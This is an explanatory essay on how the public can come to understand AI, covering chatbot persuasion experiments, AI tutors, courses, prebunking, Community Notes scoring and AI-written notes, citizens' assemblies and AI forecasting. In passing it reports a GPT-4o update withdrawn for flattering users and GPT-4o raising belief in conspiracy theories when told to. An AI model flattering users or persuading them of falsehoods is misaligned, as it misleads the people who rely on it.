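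The experiment was a hard test because every page about bixonimania came from the people who had invented it. A fake article about diabetes would have had to compete with thousands of real ones. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* describes a similar trick by Thomas Germain, who got AI tools to repeat an invented claim on a subject nobody else had written about. News about AI often starts with a single source too, since almost everything on the web about a new model comes from the company that made it on the day it is announced.

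### When chatbots help people understand

The best-known hopeful result comes from a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who also co-wrote *AI Epistemic Risks*. In the study, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to those reasons in a three-round conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average compared with people who had chatted about something else, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

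This surprised many psychologists, who had thought that conspiracy theories met emotional needs that facts couldn't address. Later experiments by members of the same group supported the simpler explanation that facts could change believers' minds. The conversations stopped working when the researchers told the AI not to use facts, and they worked about equally well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. It seems that many believers had never met anyone patient enough to answer their particular reasons.

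In experiments reported in 2026, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue either for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. The model was about as effective at increasing belief as at reducing it. A second conversation that corrected the first reversed the increase in belief, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories.

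Chatbots can also inform people who want to know something. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran trials with 2,858 people in 2025. Those who asked a chatbot about political issues came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, but people who searched the internet themselves gained just as much. These trials are a better guide to ordinary use than the conspiracy study, since most people who consult a chatbot have a question rather than a theory to defend.

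People can learn much more from a carefully designed AI tutor. Gregory Kestin and colleagues taught 194 Harvard physics students one lesson in class and another with an AI tutor. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time, even though the class used methods that usually work better than a lecture. But the instructors had written the tutor's solutions in advance, which left little room for mistakes, and the tutor showed only one step at a time. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) applies the same principle to lessons on climate change, using an AI that questions students and asks them to justify their views.

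Nobody seems to have run such a trial to teach people about AI. AI would be a natural subject, because people's reasons for underestimating or overestimating it vary as much as their reasons for believing in conspiracies. Someone who tried a chatbot in 2023 needs a different explanation from someone who has watched many staged robot videos.

### Will people choose truthful models?

Optimists argue that competition will make chatbots accurate. People want correct answers about their taxes and their health, so they will abandon a chatbot that misleads them, and companies will make their models more truthful to keep customers. This argument has some merit. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, after users complained that it flattered them absurdly.

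Users could complain about the flattery because they could see it. They can also see when a program doesn't run or a recommended restaurant has closed. But a person who asks a chatbot to explain something they don't understand can't tell a good explanation from a plausible bad one. Asking the chatbot whether it was right means relying on it again. The one-third of users who ask a chatbot to rate a news source have the same problem.

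Being convinced by an answer is evidence that it's true only if true answers convince people more often than false ones. In terms of odds:

odds that it's true, once convinced = odds before × (chance of being convinced if true ÷ chance of being convinced if false)

If a chatbot convinces someone 90 per cent of the time when it is right and 30 per cent of the time when it is wrong, being convinced triples the odds that it is right. If it convinces them 90 per cent of the time either way, being convinced is no evidence that it is right. GPT-4o came close to the second case in the conspiracy experiments. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* expects future AI to be far more persuasive than any human, and gives technical reasons why it may not be reliably truthful. Both would push the ratio between the two rates towards one, making being convinced weaker evidence that the chatbot is right.

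People don't always prefer what is true, either. In the same conspiracy experiments, the AI that promoted a theory got more favourable ratings from participants than the one that argued against it, and increased their trust in AI more. ChatGPT's popularity is weaker evidence. It had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, although GPT-5 was the least accurate of the frontier models in Suzgun's news test. That doesn't prove its users are indifferent to accuracy, since most don't use it for news. But they would hardly notice the difference, because out of ten questions, GPT-5 would get one or two wrong and the best model none or one.

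*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI has to earn people's trust by showing that it is competent, making its claims open to checking and behaving honestly, for example about what it doesn't know. Most of the paper's authors work for Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, so it matters who does the checking. Chatbot users could rely on outside testers, much as drug buyers who can't judge whether a pill works rely on regulators who have seen the trials. But the testers would need to examine the version that people are using now. Journalists from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) tested chatbots in 2025, but the answers they had collected were more than four months old when their report came out.

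## What helps a public understand faster?

Teachers, social media companies and governments have tried many ways of helping people understand difficult subjects, and some have now tried them on AI. How useful each is depends on how much it changes what people know, how long the change lasts, how many people it reaches and how soon it works. Measures that do well on one count often do badly on another. A week of discussion with experts can teach someone a great deal, but no country could provide one for every adult. A correction under a post can reach millions within a day, but it deals with only one claim.

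### Courses

More than a million people have signed up for *Elements of AI*, a free online course that the University of Helsinki and the Finnish technology company Reaktor launched in 2018. Few courses reach that many people, but sign-ups don't show whether people finished the course or learned anything. Researchers have tested students in smaller courses. In Hong Kong, Siu-Cheung Kong and colleagues taught about 120 university students machine learning for seven hours, and reported in 2021 that the students understood the basic concepts better afterwards. Tests like this usually follow soon after the last lesson, so they show that people can learn about AI quickly, but not that they remember it a year later.

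People who can name a risk may still fail to notice it in practice. For *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked 139 students, most of them in computing, to rate their concern about 12 named AI risks, such as bias. The students also rated ten AI products, including a website that ranks job applicants, from descriptions that mentioned no risk. Students specialising in AI were more concerned than others about the named risks, but they saw less risk in the products and were more willing to use them. The researchers call this "risk underappreciation". But the products had no agreed risk score, so these students may have been overconfident or may have known more about how such products work. A single survey also can't show that their courses caused the difference.

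Courses about AI go out of date, as the 2021 literacy test did. Teachers can partly avoid this by teaching pupils how to check a claim. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew found that professional fact-checkers judged unfamiliar websites better than historians did because they quickly left the page to see what other sources said about it, a practice called lateral reading. Wineburg and colleagues later tested six 50-minute lessons on it in a study of 499 American high-school students. Students who had the lessons improved more than those in ordinary classes. Lateral reading helps people decide whom to believe, and it remains just as useful as AI news changes.

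### An hour at Harvard

Talks are quicker than courses. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue at Harvard that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, the physicist who had tested an AI tutor on Harvard students, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

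Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compare the audience's answers before and after. The main question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. Eighty-nine people answered both times, and their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent:

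| Knew the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderately | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which makes the effect look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from one range's midpoint to the next. Sixty-one per cent of people didn't change their answer.

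The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of sitting in a room where the speaker plainly hoped for a higher number. Kestin and Soares reply that the poll was anonymous. The newcomers' answers changed most, as one would expect if the arguments were responsible, though people who know little about a subject may also give in to pressure more easily. Nobody checked whether the change lasted. The audience was also unusual, since its average answer started at 50.5 per cent, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 averaged 16 per cent.

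The survey measured opinions and confidence, so even a perfect control group wouldn't have shown that people understood more. Newcomers' confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale after about an hour, but a good speaker might have made them equally confident of the opposite view. A better test would have asked people to explain how an AI might come to harm its makers, and to give the best reason to doubt that it would.

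### Warning people in advance

Prebunking means teaching people to recognise a manipulation technique before they meet it, which its supporters compare to vaccination. A short video might use a harmless example to show how a false choice ("either we ban this or we all lose our jobs") works, then point out the trick.

It is cheap and can reach many people. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues reported a trial that ran such videos as YouTube ads. About 22,600 users, some of whom had seen a video, answered a test question within a day. Those who had seen one were about 5 percentage points more likely to name the technique correctly. Showing a video cost as little as five cents, or about a dollar for each additional person who could name the technique.

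The effect fades. In 2025, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues published five experiments with more than 11,000 people. Texts and videos could still have an effect after a month, while the effect of games faded sooner. People lost the benefit mainly because they forgot the lesson, and reminders made the benefit last longer. A government or platform would therefore have to keep repeating its campaign.

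Critics suspect that prebunking makes people doubt everything. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments with prebunking games and found that players called more headlines false, both true and false ones, without getting better at telling the two apart. Prebunking videos are less open to this objection than the games, because in laboratory tests viewers got better at distinguishing manipulative posts from neutral ones.

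A more basic limit of prebunking is that much of what misleads people about AI is honest but outdated information, and a video that teaches people to spot false choices doesn't protect them from it. A useful warning for AI news would tell people to look for the date, the success rate and the comparison group.

### How Community Notes chooses a correction

Corrections come after a claim but address it directly. In Community Notes on X, volunteers write short, sourced notes under posts they find misleading, and other volunteers rate how helpful each note is. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

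Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain the method under the system's original name. A program predicts every rating as a sum of four parts:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the overall average, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is in itself. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, fᵤ, by the note's viewpoint, fₙ. Each viewpoint is a position on a line with zero in the middle. As *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains, the product is positive when rater and note are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The program has no data on the raters' politics. It calculates the values that best fit the ratings, and the resulting line closely matches the political left and right.

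Suppose the general average is 0.30 and no rater is especially generous or strict. Sixteen people on the left (fᵤ = −1) and four on the right (fᵤ = +1) rate two notes:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing raters who call it helpful | 16 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Right-wing raters who call it helpful | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All raters who call it helpful | 80% | 75% |
| Note's viewpoint, fₙ | −0.50 | 0 |
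| Note's own helpfulness, iₙ | 0.20 | 0.45 |

For Note A, the formula gives 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.50 = 1 for raters on the left and 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.50 = 0 for those on the right. Shared viewpoint explains half of the left's rating, which leaves little for the note's own helpfulness. X requires a note to have an iₙ of at least 0.40 and an fₙ between −0.5 and 0.5, among other conditions. Note B passes, but Note A fails even though more people called it helpful.

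In reality Note B would still have to wait. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the program holds back notes with few ratings, roughly as if nine more people had found each one no better than average. With 20 ratings, Note B's score would be

0.45 × 20 / (20 + 9) ≈ 0.31

If later raters responded in the same way, the note would reach 0.40 after 72 ratings. The rule keeps a handful of friends from getting a note published, but it also delays publication. X has since added other scoring methods, including one that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

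### Effective notes that arrive late

Notes do reduce sharing. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts on X in spring 2023, of which 6,757 received a visible note. They compared each of these with a blend of other posts that had spread in the same way up to the moment the note appeared. The benefit depended heavily on timing:

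| Time from post to note | Fewer reposts after the note | Fewer reposts over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| All posts with notes | 46.1% | 11.6% |

Posts that got a note quickly may have differed in other ways, so speed may not explain the whole pattern. But by the time a late note appears, most people who will ever see the post have already seen it. Laprevotte reports that notes appear 26 hours after the post on average, and that X shows only about 9 per cent of the notes people propose. Meta, which has adopted X's method, shows 6 per cent.

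Reposts are also an indirect measure of understanding. Wojcik and colleagues tested understanding separately by showing notes to randomly chosen survey respondents. Those who saw a note were less likely to agree with the misleading claim, and the effect was about as large as in studies of journalists' fact-checks.

Laprevotte proposes a faster rule that would publish a note once it has stronger support than several notes X has already published. When he applied it to 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, it added 35,945 to those X had shown. Notes that both methods published appeared a median of 0.9 hours sooner under his rule. The rule would make it harder to block a note but easier for a coordinated group to get one published. Five established accounts working together could get 17.7 per cent of the notes they targeted published, compared with 4.0 per cent under X's system.

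### When AI writes the notes

X has let AI write Community Notes since September 2025. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts at first wrote between 5 and 10 per cent of the visible notes each day. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) at SpaceXAI, which runs X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes shown each day had risen by 86 per cent after a year. In June 2026 the company's own AI writer produced 52 per cent of the notes that X showed, and 42 per cent of posts with a visible note had only AI-written notes.

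Li and Bakker (2026) provide independent evidence on quality in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written about the same posts. Raters in the political centre scored the AI's notes about 10 percentage points higher, and the advantage shrank towards both extremes, especially on the right. The AI did particularly well on health and conspiracy theories but had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

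An article in Indicator, a publication about online deception, objects that power over Community Notes is passing from a large community to a few hobbyists and researchers who run bots. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted just 27 enrolled AI accounts. X responds that AI only proposes notes, and human volunteers still decide which ones the public sees. SpaceXAI has also published the code for its AI writer, which has to follow the same rules as other AI writers.

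The volunteers' vote is a safeguard, but it rewards notes that people like. The company trained one of its writing models on notes that raters had found helpful, and another program deletes notes that seem likely to fail. Approval from both political camps is good evidence that a note is fair but weaker evidence that a technical note is right, because raters on both sides may know little about the subject. The company's note-writing program also runs on Grok, the company's own AI model, so Grok may end up correcting posts about itself. The system needs many volunteers who are willing to disagree with it, but Indicator reports that the number of people writing notes each month fell by 8.4 per cent in 2025.

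### Giving a few people time to learn

Deliberation lets small groups study a question in depth. A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lot to resemble the population. They hear experts, discuss the subject for several days and make recommendations. Belgium held one on AI in 2024, whose 60 members met over three weekends. In a deliberative poll, such a group answers the same questions before and after the discussion. In 2023 Stanford University and Meta held one online about generative AI, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

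James Fishkin, the political scientist who invented deliberative polls, usually includes factual questions in them, and participants tend to answer more of these correctly at the end. Deliberations on AI have drawn attention mostly for what people wanted from companies and governments, and comparable figures for what they learned are hard to find. Some effects of deliberation last. In 2019, Fishkin's team brought more than 500 American voters together for a weekend to discuss five political issues. A year later, the participants were more engaged in politics than a control group and voted differently from it.

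Assemblies are expensive. Britain's Climate Assembly had 108 members and a budget of about £520,000, or roughly £4,800 per member. At that rate, including a million people would cost £4.8 billion. Meeting online saves on travel and hotels, and software from Stanford can moderate small groups without a human chair, but each participant still has to give up many hours.

Assemblies can also reach people who never attend. In Oregon, groups of about 20 to 24 voters have spent several days examining a ballot measure and then written a page of findings, which the state mailed to every household with a voter. John Gastil and colleagues found that people who read the page knew more about the measure, even when the facts went against their own side. A page on AI could work the same way if people trusted the group that wrote it, but it would need a date and fairly frequent updates.

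AI can take over part of the mediator's job. In *Science* in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system they called the Habermas Machine, in experiments with 5,734 people altogether:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system picks the one with the broadest support.
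4. The members criticise that draft, and the system revises it.

People preferred the AI's statement to one by a human mediator, who was another participant, not a professional, 56 per cent of the time. Groups also ended up less divided. But the experiments measured agreement, and the system doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false. Bakker and others later applied the idea to Community Notes with a system that merges several proposed notes into one. Mistakes are less likely to survive there because every note has to give its sources.

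People may also ask who controls the mediator, because a company that can word a group's conclusion can shift it slightly. Members can criticise the draft, which protects them against obvious distortions, but this protection is weaker if the subject is AI and the company that made the mediator sells AI.

### Institutions that read the evidence for everyone else

Most people will never join an assembly, and they depend on others to read the research. The International AI Safety Report summarises the research for governments. According to Bengio and colleagues, more than 30 people write it with guidance from over 100 experts, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of its advisory panel. The writers have the final say over the text and make no policy recommendations. That makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to accept the same account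 of the facts.

The obvious weakness of such a report is that it's slow, since the two editions so far came out about a year apart. Its team responded with two short updates in late 2025. A reader can also object that a text reviewed by so many experts will be cautious and may lag behind the best individual judgement. That caution has some value, because an official who cites the report doesn't have to defend one scientist's opinion.

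Forecasting panels are quicker and easier to hold to account. LEAP publishes dated numerical forecasts, so anyone can later see how wrong they were. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, compares predictions from experts, an online community and three companies' AI systems in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which also includes the AI systems' reasons. Forecasters underestimated AI for years, which is a good reason not to treat their medians as facts. Their forecasts are still worth considering, because people who make no written forecasts can be equally wrong without anyone noticing.

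Journalists who specialise in AI can turn all this into something people will read. There is little direct evidence on how much they improve public knowledge, but research on health news suggests that careful wording needn't drive readers away. In a trial published in 2019, Rachel Adams and colleagues at Cardiff University worked with nine British press offices on 312 press releases. When a release included a plain statement that a study couldn't prove cause and effect, more of the news stories included one too, and newspapers were no less likely to cover the study. Press offices could choose whether to keep the researchers' wording, so the comparison wasn't fully random. Even so, AI companies could start adding a success rate and a list of conditions to their announcements now.

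### Preparing for a crisis

In an emergency, people need reliable information within minutes. Seger describes a false rumour on WhatsApp in 2019 that Britain's Metro Bank was in trouble. The bank was solvent, but customers withdrew money, partly because its share price had been falling. One of the four crises imagined in the Demos workshop was a larger version of this, with deepfakes of trusted financial figures and real but small thefts that people took as signs of a cover-up.

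The workshop identified seven areas for the government to work on. Two would help as soon as a crisis began: agreed procedures for online platforms, and emergency plans that cover failures of information as well as physical damage. The other five, which are local news, media literacy, provenance data, cybersecurity and managing risks from AI, take years but make a crisis less likely or less severe. *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) describes a separate report in which the Alan Turing Institute also asks the government for a crisis plan specifically for AI.

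Nobody has tested whether the Demos proposals would work, and an emergency plan could tempt a government to suppress criticism. Only 43 per cent of Britons consider their government trustworthy, according to Seger, so many would suspect even an honest government of doing this. The best argument for having a plan is that doing nothing also does harm, as it did in Southport when officials stayed silent. A plan can limit the danger of suppression by requiring officials to publish what they know and what they don't, and by leaving other people's lawful posts alone.

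### AI that checks claims and makes forecasts

Checking a claim about AI is mostly clerical work, such as finding the original paper, its date and any later correction. A reader of the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, argues that AI will help public understanding mainly by making this work easier. That seems right, but people also have to use the results well. In an experiment published in 2024, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues gave more than 2,000 Americans fact-checks by ChatGPT. The model identified most of the false headlines, yet the fact-checks didn't make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. When it wrongly called a true headline false, people believed the headline less. Today's models make fewer mistakes, but some remain, and an answer that links to the original source gives people a way to notice them that a bare verdict doesn't.

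AI has improved dramatically at forecasting. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, shows how a team of the best AI bots caught up with a team of professional forecasters on Metaculus. A negative score means that the bots did worse:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
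| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer result was a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. Human professionals still took the top four individual places and six of the top ten. The choice of bots also matters, since a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July, but it relied on human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls this a fundamental flaw and adds that AI hasn't matched superforecasters in the company's own small sample of client work. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here, but its criticism of the old comparison is fair. The institute planned a new round with human forecasters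 for this autumn. The Metaculus result avoids the problem because people and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

With a cheap, accurate forecasting bot, a school or a small business could find out what AI will probably be able to do next year, which only large organisations can afford to do now. But most forecasting contests use questions that are resolved within months, so a good record on them is weaker evidence that a bot can forecast 2035. A bot may also be less reliable on questions that affect its maker, such as whether a rival's model will overtake it. Users can compare bots from several companies and check their past forecasts on a public scoreboard, but there is no scoreboard for most of the explanations that chatbots give.

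### Which measures are fast enough

These measures take anything from a day to several years, and AI changes in the meantime. The last column below assumes that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months:

| Measure | Time it takes | Growth in task length meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay before a Community Note appears | 26 hours | less than 1% |
| LEAP survey, from last answers to publication | about 1 month | 1.2 times |
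| Britain's Climate Assembly, from first meeting to final report | 8 months | 4 times |
| International AI Safety Report, from one edition to the next | about 1 year | 8 times |
| A three-year school course | 3 years | 512 times |

Even at half that speed, the tasks AI can complete would become about 23 times longer during the course. So a teacher can't tell pupils at the start what AI will be able to do when they leave, and if an assembly spends eight months listing AI's abilities, the list will be out of date when it is published.

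Slow measures are better suited to questions whose answers change slowly, such as who should pay when an AI causes harm, or how to tell whether a source has a good record. Fast measures can deal with this month's news, but a note corrects only a post that somebody has already flagged, and a forecast helps only people who look it up. Pupils who learn to ask when somebody last tested a claim, and on which model, can find out for themselves when a lesson is out of date.
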